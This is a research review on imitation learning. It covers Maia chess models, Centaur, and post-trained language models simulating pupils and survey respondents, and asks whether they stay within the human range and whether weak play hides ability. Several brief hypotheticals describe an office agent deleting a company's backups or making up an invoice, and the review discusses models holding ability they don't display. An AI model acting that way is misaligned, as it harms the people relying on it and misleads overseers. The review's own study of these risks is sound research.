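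The last condition in the table is the hardest to meet. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a model can't represent the demonstrator exactly. It measures the difference between two policies by comparing the probabilities they give to complete sequences, with zero meaning that the policies are identical. Even if the model could represent a policy very close to the demonstrator's, next-token prediction may produce a worse one, whose difference from the demonstrator is larger by a factor proportional to the sequence length. If the best available policy had a difference of 0.0005, for instance, the chosen one might have a difference of around 0.02 for 40 tokens and 0.5 for 1,000, ignoring a constant factor.

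Rohatgi and colleagues show that every training method that adds up a separate error for each token has this weakness in the worst case. A different method avoids it in theory but takes too much computation to be practical. These results show what can happen, but they don't measure how fast errors grow in actual language models. Even so, they mean an agent's developers can't rely on the more hopeful theorem without checking whether its conditions hold.

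### New positions and a shuffled start

Errors compound only if unfamiliar situations make a model's predictions worse. In chess, predictions usually don't get worse just because a position is new. Ruoss and colleagues trained their network on about 530 million positions and tested it on positions from other games. Only 14.7 percent of the test positions were in the training data, and most of those came from very early in the game. The network still reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33 percent of their starting positions were in its training data.

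The network can't have memorized the answers, so it must have learned something that applies to new positions. This is encouraging for imitation, because a model can still use what it learned when it reaches positions that aren't in its training data. But the network learned from an engine, so its strength shows what this kind of training can achieve, not how faithfully a model of human players would imitate them.

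Chess960 is a harder test because it shuffles the pieces on each side's back row before the game, which makes memorized openings useless, though the pieces move as usual and checkmate still wins. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) write in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* that the same searchless network falls from grandmaster strength to "closer to amateur level" in Chess960. They attribute this finding to Ruoss and colleagues and don't give a Chess960 rating, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Some of the drop may come from castling, which can start from unfamiliar squares.

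In their own experiment, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the network's internal activity whether a position contained a particular feature, such as a knight on a well-protected advanced square. They then tested the probes on 240 Chess960 positions chosen by experts. With their most accurate type of probe, accuracy for the knight feature fell from 83.6 to 72.4 percent. Across all six features, the drop ranged from about 4 to 11 percentage points.

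Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns instead of understanding, which goes further than their results. The probes were trained on standard chess positions, so they may have failed to carry over even if the network still represented the features in another form. The experiment also didn't test whether the network chose worse moves. If the reported loss of strength is real, it is the more important finding, and it counts against assuming that good play in standard chess will survive a change in setup.

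The two cases are compatible. A new position from an ordinary game resembles millions of others because it developed from the same starting point through the kinds of moves people make. A Chess960 opening puts familiar pieces in arrangements that ordinary games almost never produce. Allie's illegal moves fit this pattern, since they were more common in positions created by random play.

A language-model agent will face both kinds of novelty. A routine request worded in a new way is like a new position from an ordinary game. A task that has gone wrong for several hundred steps, and filled the agent's input with its own mistakes, may be more like Chess960.

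## Do language models trained on human behavior stay within the human range?

Language models can learn to predict people's choices quite accurately, but they don't reliably stay within the human range. Centaur, a model trained on millions of choices from psychology experiments, predicts people better than the specialized models psychologists use, but it behaves less like a person when it continues from its own choices. The post-training that turns a base model into an assistant usually makes it less human-like, and assistants told to act like schoolchildren answer nearly every question correctly. Most of this research measures skill or typical behavior in settings where a model can't do anything extreme.

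### Three meanings of "moderate"

A model can stay within the human range in one respect and leave it in another.

- **Average skill:** the model succeeds about as often as the people it imitates.
- **Typical choices:** in each situation, the model chooses each option about as often as they do.
- **No extreme actions:** the model never does something drastic that people in its position would almost never do.

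Suppose pupils average 69 percent on a reading test. A model could get the same score by answering the hardest questions correctly and missing the easiest ones. Its skill would be average, but no pupil makes that pattern of mistakes.

Typical answers don't guarantee average skill either. If 60 percent of pupils answer each question correctly, a model that always gives the most common answer gets a perfect score. Sampling answers as often as pupils give them fixes the average but can still miss the differences between pupils. Suppose half the pupils answer 90 percent of questions correctly and the other half 50 percent. A model that answers each question correctly 70 percent of the time has the right average, but on a 40-question test nearly all its simulated pupils will score between 55 and 85 percent, instead of clustering around 50 and 90 percent as the real pupils would.

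Extreme actions are a separate matter from average skill and typical choices. An office agent could do ordinary work on 9,999 tasks and delete the company's backups on the next one, and its average skill and typical choices would both still look normal. A system can also be far better than people at a task without taking extreme actions, as a pocket calculator is at arithmetic.

### Centaur, a counterpart of Maia

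In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, the closest counterpart of Maia among language models. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. Many of the experiments use "bandit" tasks, in which a participant repeatedly chooses between options, such as slot machines, and learns from the payouts which is better.

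Like Maia, Centaur was trained to minimize cross-entropy, with the loss computed only on the words that recorded a participant's response. Training did not reward good choices, so Centaur is strictly an imitation model. The researchers left Llama's parameters unchanged and trained only a set of added ones, equal to 0.15 percent of the original number. Most of what Centaur can do therefore comes from Llama's earlier training on text.

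The researchers trained Centaur on 90 percent of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its average cross-entropy was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. These values mean that the models typically gave the participant's choice a probability of 64, 56 and 57 percent, respectively. Centaur did better than the specialized models in all but one experiment.

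Centaur also predicted choices in experiments that differed from its training data. One used a familiar task with a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships. Another had three slot machines, while the most similar experiments in Psych-101 had two. In a study of logical reasoning, a subject the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data, Centaur's error was 1.65, lower than Llama's 1.92, but Centaur still gave people's actual answers a typical probability of only about 19 percent.

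### When Centaur continues from its own choices

In these tests, Centaur predicted one choice at a time and then received the person's actual choice. Good predictions of this kind don't guarantee human-like behavior when a model acts by itself.

A person might choose machine 1 on the first 55 trials of an experiment, notice that it has stopped paying well, and choose machine 2 on the other 45. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice would be right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first. If the same model played the game itself, it would choose the same machine on every trial.

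Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play by itself. In the horizon task, participants make four choices as instructed and then either one or six free choices. Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8, with nearly the same spread. It also explored uncertain options about as much as people did. In another task, its simulated participants differed in how they learned, as real ones do. Some learned only from which choices had been rewarded, some used a model of how the task worked, and others mixed the two.

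Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, reached a less favorable conclusion. They also used the horizon task, but measured how often Centaur chose the better machine as the number of remaining choices changed. People explore more when they have six free choices, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur's choices didn't show this effect. The two studies disagree about how well Centaur explores, but its total score could match people's even if its pattern of choices didn't. A similar score is therefore evidence of average skill, but only weak evidence that Centaur makes typical choices.

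In another of their tasks, one machine paid out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and after 50 trials the chances switched. Centaur predicted choices better than an ordinary Llama model of similar size, but adapted less clearly to the switch when it played by itself. In some runs it kept choosing the first machine after the switch, and in others it moved between the machines almost at random. The comparison data for this task came from a simple learning formula instead of real people, so the results are better evidence that Centaur often failed to adapt than of how far it was from human behavior.

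Namazova and colleagues also gave Centaur the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which wasn't in its training data. Participants have to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards, such as matching them by color or shape, and notice when the rule changes. Centaur made many more errors than people did, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

A plausible explanation for the stuck runs is that Centaur's own choices became evidence about the person it was imitating. Somebody who has chosen machine 1 forty times in a row will probably choose it again, so each repetition makes the next one more likely. This is a form of the compounding error described earlier, and it occurred in a task with two options and a hundred trials, much simpler than most work a company would give an agent.

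Centaur's simulated choices can still be accurate enough to be useful, depending on the task. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), researchers had AI agents develop psychological theories from experiments on Centaur. In each experiment, 25 simulated participants each made about 96 choices between pairs of options. The researchers then checked the theories against ten experiments with real people and report that such theories can generalize to humans.

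### Limits that aren't in the data

People forget things and need time to react. Transcripts show the results of these limits, but a language model trained on transcripts doesn't have the limits itself.

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur's short-term memory. It could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly remember about seven, according to a press report quoted on the blog ArnoldIT (*The Human Mind in Software*, 2025). Bowers also said that Centaur could be prompted to give reaction times of one millisecond. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that critics see such results as a reason not to trust Centaur as an explanation of human thinking.

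Centaur's digit recall is clearly outside the human range, but it is easy to explain, since the list stays in the model's input and Centaur can copy it. The reaction times are harder to interpret because the quoted report doesn't give the prompt, and a model that writes "1 millisecond" hasn't reacted to anything in one millisecond. Neither result is dangerous, but they show that a model can predict people well across 160 experiments without learning a limit that applies to everyone in them.

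Other critics, Liu and Ding (2025), argue in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* that Centaur has a fundamental problem with understanding instructions. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, they changed multiple-choice questions from its training data to include the instruction "Please choose option A". A person who understood this would choose A. Ding suspects that Centaur learned statistical shortcuts for guessing the answers. A high score won't reveal this problem if the test questions allow the same shortcuts as the training questions.

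*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found a related weakness in language models more generally. When changing a few words altered a question's meaning, the models didn't adjust their answers as people did. Centaur's success with magic carpets is some evidence against this criticism, but a new story leaves the structure of the task the same, while a small change in meaning can require a completely different answer.

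Critics also object that matching human behavior doesn't show that a model thinks like a person. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step toward a model of behavior without cognition, because it offers no mechanism for human thought. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that a system that thinks and one that doesn't could produce the same outputs. This objection matters more for predicting an agent in a new situation than for predicting Centaur in experiments like those already tested, because two systems that agree on every past test can have different mechanisms and may behave differently on the next one.

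### What post-training changes

Centaur's extra training made it more like people, but the usual kinds of post-training have the opposite effect. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on Psych-201, an expanded collection covering 208,021 people and about 25.9 million responses. The base model predicted people's responses better in almost every comparison.

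The researchers measured the differences as effect sizes, which divide the difference between two averages by the variation in the data, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The average loss was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. For the instruction-following versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, the loss grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Post-training therefore has a small but consistent effect, which has been growing even as base models get better at predicting people.

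Post-training changes which answers a model prefers, as well as how varied its answers are. Binz and colleagues found that models matched people's choices less often after post-training. If post-training only made a model less varied, as a lower temperature does, its top choice would stay the same and it would match people's choices at least as often as before. The drop was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. People make systematic errors in reasoning, and developers train models to avoid them.

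Further training doesn't always make models less human-like. Centaur also predicted people better than its base model did on tasks in Psych-201 that it hadn't been trained on, with an average gain of 0.28. It matters whether the training rewards the answer a person gave, as Centaur's did, or a good answer, as an assistant's does.

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, studied opinions, which often have no correct answer. They tested three base models and their post-trained versions on 59 questions from a Pew Research Center survey about the American economy. In the emulation task, the model answered interview questions in its own words, as a participant would, and another language model sorted the answers into the survey's four categories. In the estimation task, the model directly stated what percentage of people would choose each answer.

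The table gives the average difference between each model's percentages and the real ones. The measure, total variation distance, is the share of responses that would have to change for the two to match. If people divide 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent among four answers and a model divides 70, 20, 10 and 0, the distance is 0.30. A guess of 25 percent for every answer had an average distance of 0.271.

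| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Post-training made every model much worse at answering like people, but it usually made them better at describing people's answers. Claude Opus 4.6, an assistant from Anthropic, had the lowest error in estimating people's answers, at 0.142. An assistant can therefore describe the human range well and still answer outside it.

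The base models did better, but by this measure they beat equal percentages in only 11 of 21 comparisons. They beat equal percentages in 20 of 21 on a measure that gives partial credit for answers close to the right one, such as "somewhat agree" instead of "strongly agree".

Grief-Albert and colleagues also asked the models to answer as members of six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and Protestants. Base models made the groups about 70 percent as different from one another as they really are, while post-trained models made them about twice as different. A Republican simulated by a post-trained model was therefore too stereotypical, even if none of its individual opinions was unusual.

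The researchers suggest that a post-trained model may be playing a character who is playing another character. The Assistant pretends to be a Republican voter, and the portrayal loses some of the variety among real voters. This fits the account by Marks and colleagues, in which post-training selects the Assistant from the many characters in a base model. A simpler possibility is that post-training reduces variety without any such character. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. It also used fairly small models, because developers don't release the base versions of their most capable ones.

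Other comparisons had similar results. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) tested how well models predict human conversation. Base models predicted it about as well as their own output. Instruction-trained models predicted their own output very well and human text much less well. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes models as acting like an "average persona". In a number-choosing game, for example, GPT-4 chose less popular numbers much less often than people did.

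Base models aren't always better, however. *SimBench* (2025), which drew its tests from 20 datasets, found that they were better at simulating groups whose answers varied widely, while instruction-trained models did better when people mostly agreed. A later version tested 45 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, and ten models scored below zero, meaning they were less accurate than a guess that gave every answer the same percentage.

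This evidence counts against a premise of the argument from chess to agents, that post-training leaves human-like behavior in place. But a less human-like model isn't necessarily more dangerous. For example, some people will help a friend commit insurance fraud, so an assistant that always refuses is less typical of people than a base model that sometimes agrees, but it is also safer.

### Models that are too good at being average

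Education researchers want simulated pupils to try out test questions or train teachers without real children. The simulations usually display more knowledge than the pupils they are meant to imitate.

In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) gave six language models a Norwegian reading test taken by pupils aged 8 to 11. They told the models to answer as a typical fifth-grader would, and added that the student might not always answer correctly.

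| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1,198 real pupils | 68.7% |
| Random guessing | 37.8% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.5% |

The more capable models were the least realistic. Real pupils' scores varied widely, while nearly all the simulated pupils had almost perfect scores. As a result, random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to that of real pupils than any model did.

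American tests give similar results. In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar gave 11 models 489 questions from national tests for grades 4, 8 and 12. Without instructions to act like a pupil, the strong general models did better than the average pupil in every grade. Some weaker models were close to average, apparently by coincidence. Kochmar told Education Week (2025) that simulated students "fail in different ways than humans", so even a model with the right score may be a poor guide to children's mistakes.

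Instructions can also push a model too far in the other direction. *StudentSim* (2026) notes that simulated students may solve problems above their supposed level, or exaggerate their weakness and miss problems a real student would solve. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found that when models write out a beginner's reasoning, they tend to produce smooth, consistent explanations, whereas real beginners are tentative and jump between ideas. Giving the models more context made this worse. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) uses the term "competence leakage" for the general problem of simulated learners revealing knowledge or reasoning they aren't supposed to have.

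Post-trained models are fairly good at estimating people's opinions, but that doesn't make them good at estimating which questions people find hard. In a study described in The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding*, GPT-5's ratings of difficulty had a correlation of only 0.34 with the difficulty for people, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The older GPT-4.1 reached 0.44.

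Most of these results don't test imitation training, so they are weaker evidence against human-like imitation than they look. Balog and Bakken's six models were assistants trained to be correct and then asked to pretend to be Norwegian pupils. They had not been trained on such pupils' answers. Maia-2, by contrast, learned to imitate players rated 1100 from a huge number of their moves. A fair counterpart would be a language model trained on the answers of many pupils whose reading ability was known.

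Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) explain in *Playing Dumb* that they study skill levels in chess because ratings measure players' skill and engines can check their moves, whereas proficiency and relevant knowledge are hard to measure in ordinary language. They cite Guo, Shi and Li's *LLMs are too smart to be average* to support the point that simulated beginners may keep an expert's reasoning.

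Describing a person in more detail doesn't replace measuring their skill. Binz and colleagues (2026) told models each participant's age, gender, nationality and education, where known, and sometimes their questionnaire answers. This had almost no effect on how well the models predicted individuals, with effect sizes from −0.02 to 0.02. A chess rating works better because it comes from the same activity the model has to predict.

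Balog and Bakken's system first takes a limited number of statements from the text, and the model then has to answer from those statements alone. This imitates a child's limited working memory and brought the scores closer to those of real pupils. Because the restriction was added from outside the model, the human-like result might not remain if an agent could reread the whole text.

### Which features of chess these studies share

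The studies resemble chess in different ways, and this affects what each of them can show about imitation.

| Study | Present, as in chess | Missing, unlike in chess | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, by Binz and colleagues | Few options; instructions and earlier choices in the input; millions of recorded decisions | A measured skill level for each person | Typical choices |
| Centaur playing by itself, by Namazova and colleagues | Few options; scored results; a fresh start for each run | Real people as the comparison in one of the three tasks | Typical choices over many steps |
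| Survey answers, by Grief-Albert and colleagues | Four answer categories; known human percentages | Correct answers; the experiences behind a person's opinion | Typical choices |
| Reading tests, by Balog and Bakken | All the necessary text in the input; answers that a program can grade | Training on the pupils' own answers; a measured reading level in the prompt | Average skill |

In all four studies, none of the available answers can hurt anyone, which is also the feature of chess that matters most for safety. At worst, a participant in a bandit task chooses the wrong slot machine or a pupil ticks the wrong box. Even the free-text interview replies are sorted into four categories, so a threatening reply and a polite one could count as the same opinion. These studies therefore provide almost no evidence about extreme actions.

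### From answers to actions

An agent that uses a computer has more opportunities to do something extreme. Recordings of people working on computers or playing open-ended video games would be better training data for it than finished web pages, because they show each step and what was on the screen. They would still leave out anything that happened away from the screen, such as a phone call from a manager.

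The usual way to test such an agent is to count how many tasks it completes, which measures skill. An agent that completes 70 percent of a set of tasks, just as people do, may still fail in different ways. For example, a person who can't find an invoice might ask a colleague, while an agent might make up the invoice. Measuring how typical an agent's choices are would require records of what many people did at the same step. Such records are hard to get for long computer tasks because hardly any two are identical, as with chess positions from the middle of a game. Grief-Albert and colleagues name longer conversations and simulations with agents as natural next steps for their research.

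Rare actions can barely change cross-entropy, just as they can barely change move-matching accuracy. Suppose a model moves 0.1 percent of its probability from ordinary options to a disastrous one. Its cross-entropy rises by about 0.001, which wouldn't be visible in a figure such as Centaur's 0.44. But if the disastrous option were available at every step, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 steps would be about 63 percent. Cohen and Hutter may be right that a sufficiently accurate imitator wouldn't cause a catastrophe, but these studies measure accuracy much too coarsely to show that a particular model is accurate enough.

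Testing for extreme actions directly takes many trials. If an agent completes 10,000 independent tasks without one, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at the 95 percent confidence level, or around 300 extreme actions in a million tasks. The test tasks also have to make such actions possible and sometimes tempting, for example by giving the agent permission to delete files it doesn't need to touch. Otherwise, as in chess, the agent could have a perfect record only because it had no opportunity or reason to take an extreme action.

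## Does a model that plays weakly lack the ability to play well?

A model that plays weakly may still have the ability to play well. When Maia-2 is given a low rating and blunders, its internal activity still contains nearly all the information about threats that it has at a high rating. Researchers recovered many of the stronger moves by changing only a small part of the network. A study of its successor, Maia-3, found that a higher rating makes later layers of the network contribute more. Moderate play is therefore weak evidence of moderate ability. Nobody has shown whether a language model that imitates a novice works in the same way.

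### Two explanations for weak play

Maia-2 uses the same parameters at every rating, so the network that plays at 1100 can clearly play better if a user enters a higher rating. It is less clear what happens inside the network when the rating is low.

Jiao and colleagues compare two hypotheses. The first is that a low rating makes the network represent less, so that its internal activity no longer registers, say, an attack on its queen. The information needed for a good move would then be missing. The second is that the network still represents the attack, but that information has less influence on the move. In that case, a small change to how the network uses its information could be enough to produce strong play.

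The researchers kept the board and Maia-2's parameters fixed and changed only the rating, which has 11 settings from below 1100 to 2000 and above. They searched Lichess games for positions where Maia-2 predicts a poor move at low settings, switches to the engine's best move at some higher setting, and predicts that move at every setting above it. They kept the 1.15 million positions where the lowest setting produces a blunder.

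This set includes only positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at the lowest setting and right at the highest. The low accuracy figures below therefore don't measure how accurately it usually plays as a weak player.

### What the network represents at each rating

Jiao and colleagues wrote programs to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a pinned knight, an exposed king, or a piece on a particular square with more attackers than defenders. In 93.6 percent of the positions, Maia-2 responded appropriately to at least one of these concepts at high ratings but not at low ones.

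The researchers trained a probe on the network's internal activity for each concept and rating. The probes were right about 96 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy for a typical concept varied by only about half a percentage point across ratings. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93 percent accurate at the lowest, so the network represents the concepts in nearly the same form at both ratings.

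This counts strongly against the first hypothesis for these concepts, but Maia-2's design makes the result less surprising. One part of the network processes the board before the rating has any effect, and later parts add to its output instead of replacing it. Facts that the first part extracts can therefore easily remain available at every rating.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, studied an 80-layer language model in conversations about research. A probe for the other speaker's expertise was most accurate at layer 8, at 79 percent. Changing that information at layer 8 had almost no effect on the model's final layer, while the same change at layer 36 had 86 percent of the maximum effect. The experiment used one model and only 28 artificial conversations, but it shows why Jiao and colleagues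 needed to intervene in Maia-2 as well as probe it.

### Recovering the stronger moves

Maia-2's final output layer turns the network's internal activity into a score for each move. It contains 8.2 percent of the parameters and receives no rating directly. Jiao and colleagues froze the rest of the network and retrained this layer to give the best move at every rating. They trained a separate version of the layer for each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions.

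In a second experiment, the researchers left all the model's parameters unchanged and altered its internal activity during play. They used a sparse autoencoder, an added network that breaks activity down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They then amplified the features most closely associated with a concept, a technique called steering. For comparison, they also amplified randomly chosen features.

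The table shows how often Maia-2 chose the best move in positions that the researchers hadn't used for training.

| Rating given to Maia-2 | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
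| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Retraining nearly closed the gap between low and high ratings. At the ratings where Maia-2 had chosen a worse move, its blunder rate fell from 52.5 to 8.0 percent. Steering closed less of the gap, but it did much better than amplifying random features. It changed the probes' accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Could the retraining have taught the network something new?

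The retrained layer learned from the best moves, so some of its success might come from that training and not from what the model had already learned. A chess position contains everything needed to work out the best move, but if someone trained a large new network on the raw board and it played well, the network would have learned that skill in training.

Jiao and colleagues limit this problem by retraining a single linear layer, which can only reweight information from earlier layers and can't carry out a long calculation of its own. They also ran two control experiments.

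They first tested each retrained layer on positions involving other concepts. On average, the retrained layers did worse than the unchanged network at every rating band except the lowest, so the training had not made Maia-2 a better player in general.

In the second, they trained the layer only on the network's internal activity at the highest rating, then used it at all ratings. Accuracy in the lowest band still reached 80.0 percent. The layer can't have learned special corrections for weak states, because its training included no examples from low ratings. Its labels were moves that Maia-2 already chose at the highest rating, so they were no better than the moves the network could find by itself.

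The researchers trained and tested each layer only on positions where the best move dealt with that layer's concept. If the concept is a poorly defended enemy piece on e5, the layer could do well by learning to favor any capture on e5, without evaluating the rest of the board. That shortcut would also carry over from high ratings to low ones and fail on other concepts, so neither control rules it out.

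Steering is a useful check because it leaves Maia-2's output layer in place. Amplifying the network's representation of a threat improved its moves, so the network must already have connected that threat to a suitable response. But the researchers tested steering on the same kind of position, where responding to the threat was always right.

It would help to test positions where the threat is present but the best move ignores it, and to retrain the output layer of a network that had learned only from weak players' games. If that network improved just as much, most of the improvement would be due to the retraining itself. Until those tests are done, 82.8 percent is best treated as an upper estimate of what the weak state already contained. The evidence is stronger for the more modest claim that Maia-2 at a low rating represents threats it fails to act on.

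All 172 concepts are also static, meaning a program can detect them from the current board without considering future moves. Jiao and colleagues didn't test whether a low rating removes a plan such as giving up a rook to force checkmate three moves later. A network could represent every threat on the current board equally well at all ratings and still compute fewer of their consequences when the rating is low.

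### A higher rating uses deeper layers

In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied where in the network a rating has its effect. He used a version of Maia-3 with 23 million parameters and eight layers. Each layer has 16 attention heads, which pass information between squares. The model receives the rating as a mixture of two learned lists of numbers, one for weak play and one for strong play. The strong-play list makes up 14 percent of the mixture at a rating of 700 and 50 percent at 2500.

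Litman removed each of the 128 heads in turn and measured how much the score of a particular move changed. He then averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighting each head by the size of its effect. For example, if removing heads in layer 2 changes the score by 3 in total and removing heads in layer 6 changes it by 1, the weighted average is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1)/4, or layer 3. If the effect of layer 6 grows to 3, the average rises to layer 4, even though layer 2's effect hasn't changed.

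His main test used forks, here meaning moves that attack the king and queen at once. He included only positions where the fork was Maia-3's first choice at every rating from 700 to 2500. The weighted average still moved deeper as the rating rose, by 0.88 layers for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers for pawn, bishop and rook forks. It moved deeper at every 100-point step for all four pieces. A higher rating can therefore change how the network arrives at a move even when the move stays the same.

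The shift toward deeper layers at higher ratings also occurred for quiet moves with no immediate threat and for blunders, where it was 0.21 to 0.32 layers. The model gave the blunders less probability as the rating rose, so growing confidence in a move can't explain the shift. A second method, which tracked how late in the network a fork's score approached its final value, gave a similar result.

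One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount to forks at all ratings. Two heads in later layers became four to eight times more important for knight forks as the rating rose, and together accounted for 30 percent of the total effect at 2500. One of these two heads links valuable pieces to the squares from which a knight could attack them. Litman suggests that the early head does basic work needed at every level, while stronger play adds more specialized work in later layers.

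Puzzles with checkmate in one, two and three moves showed similar shifts, so deeper layers don't necessarily mean looking further ahead in the game. The study is also by a single researcher and reports full results for only one size of Maia-3, although he says early results for a smaller and a larger version agree.

### How the two results fit together

Both studies support the view that at a low rating, the network still represents the basic facts about the board, but the later processing that would turn them into a strong move contributes less. The early head in Litman's study contributes steadily across ratings, which fits the stable probe results. The later heads contribute more as the rating rises, and they could be part of what lets Maia-3 act on a threat at high ratings.

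This combination is only plausible, since the studies used different networks and measured different things. Jiao and colleagues didn't remove attention heads, and Litman didn't test which concepts were present at each rating.

Litman's result is also compatible with a version of the first hypothesis. The forks in Jiao and colleagues' list are already on the board, while Litman studied moves that would create one. If the later heads help to find such moves, the network may do only part of that computation at a low rating. Both hypotheses could then be partly right, because the weak network would represent present threats fully but represent less about what its next move could achieve.

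### When a model infers the player's skill

Language models are not given a rating, so they must infer an author's skill from the text. A small chess model shows that this can also keep a model from using its full ability. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained networks to predict human games one character at a time, without the players' ratings. A probe on the larger network could still distinguish players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent for a probe on an untrained network.

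From the normal starting position, this network scored 69.6 percent against the weakest level of Stockfish. When each game began with 20 random moves, it scored 16.7 percent. Karvonen then took the average difference between the network's activity in strong players' games and in weak players' games, and added it to the network's activity during play. This raised the score after random moves to 43.2 percent and the score from the normal start slightly, to 72.3 percent.

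Karvonen's explanation is that random moves look like bad players' moves, so the network continues the game as bad players would. His skill probe classified 99.4 percent of these games as low-skill, which supports this. The score didn't return to normal, so unfamiliar positions may also have made the game harder for the network.

A language-model agent could face a similar problem. Its own earlier actions would become evidence about whom to imitate, as may have happened with Centaur, so several clumsy steps could lead to more even though the agent was still able to do better.

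### What this suggests about language models

Maia-2's training rewarded it for predicting weak players accurately, so it gives weak moves at low ratings without needing a goal of hiding anything. Jiao and colleagues don't claim that language models share this mechanism, or that weak answers are a sign of deliberate concealment.

There is some reason to suspect that a language model imitating a novice retains abilities it doesn't show. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), models told to hold a particular misconception dropped it after feedback and solved the problem, whether or not the feedback addressed the misconception.

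The closest experiment with internal measurements is about beliefs rather than skill. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had language models play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted some claims now known to be false. They used probes that distinguish true statements from false ones, scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

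Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers made it play the roles convincingly. But the false claims that the figures would have believed moved only 0.05 toward the true end of the scale. When challenged, the model defended those claims 14 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for true claims that the figures would also have accepted. It could speak as Darwin while still representing his mistaken beliefs as false, much as Maia-2 represents threats that its moves don't address.

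By contrast, more intensive character training moved the false claims 0.12 toward the true end, and the model defended them 62 percent of the time. A model's output can therefore look much the same whether training has changed what it represents a little or a lot. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes may respond to how plausible a statement sounds, and they didn't measure ability at a task.

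A model can also have better internal information than its output shows when nobody has asked it to perform weakly. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), models judged whether proposed answers to planning problems were valid. In 32 percent of cases, a probe of the model's internal activity was right and the model's own judgment was wrong. But the researchers trained the probe with correct labels, so it may have found patterns that the model couldn't use itself. The same problem applies to Maia-2's retrained layer.

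An agent that behaves like an average office worker may be incapable of better work, or its instructions and recent history may call for average work. In the second case, changing the prompt could produce much more capable behavior without further training. Jiao and colleagues therefore recommend testing models under varied instructions and roles. However, better chess moves at a low rating are evidence of ability, and they don't show that a restrained agent is inclined to do something drastic.

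### What a comparable language test would need

A fair test would first need a model that reliably imitates a given level of proficiency, and telling a model to act like a beginner doesn't produce one. *StudentSim* comes closer to Maia-2's training, because it trains its simulators on real learners' records and scores them on other records from the same learners.

The test would also need a separate measure of knowledge, because low scores alone are ambiguous. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026) points out that a model that answers half the questions correctly may be holding back as instructed, may find the subject hard, or may be using a bad method that sometimes works. Researchers could reduce this ambiguity by choosing questions that the same model answers correctly when simulating an expert and incorrectly when simulating a novice. *Towards Valid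 Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes specifying exactly what a simulated student knows, though it reports no experiments.

Researchers would then have to check whether the novice state contains the relevant knowledge and whether a limited change recovers the expert answer. The controls should include a model that never had the ability and questions where the obvious use of the knowledge gives the wrong answer.

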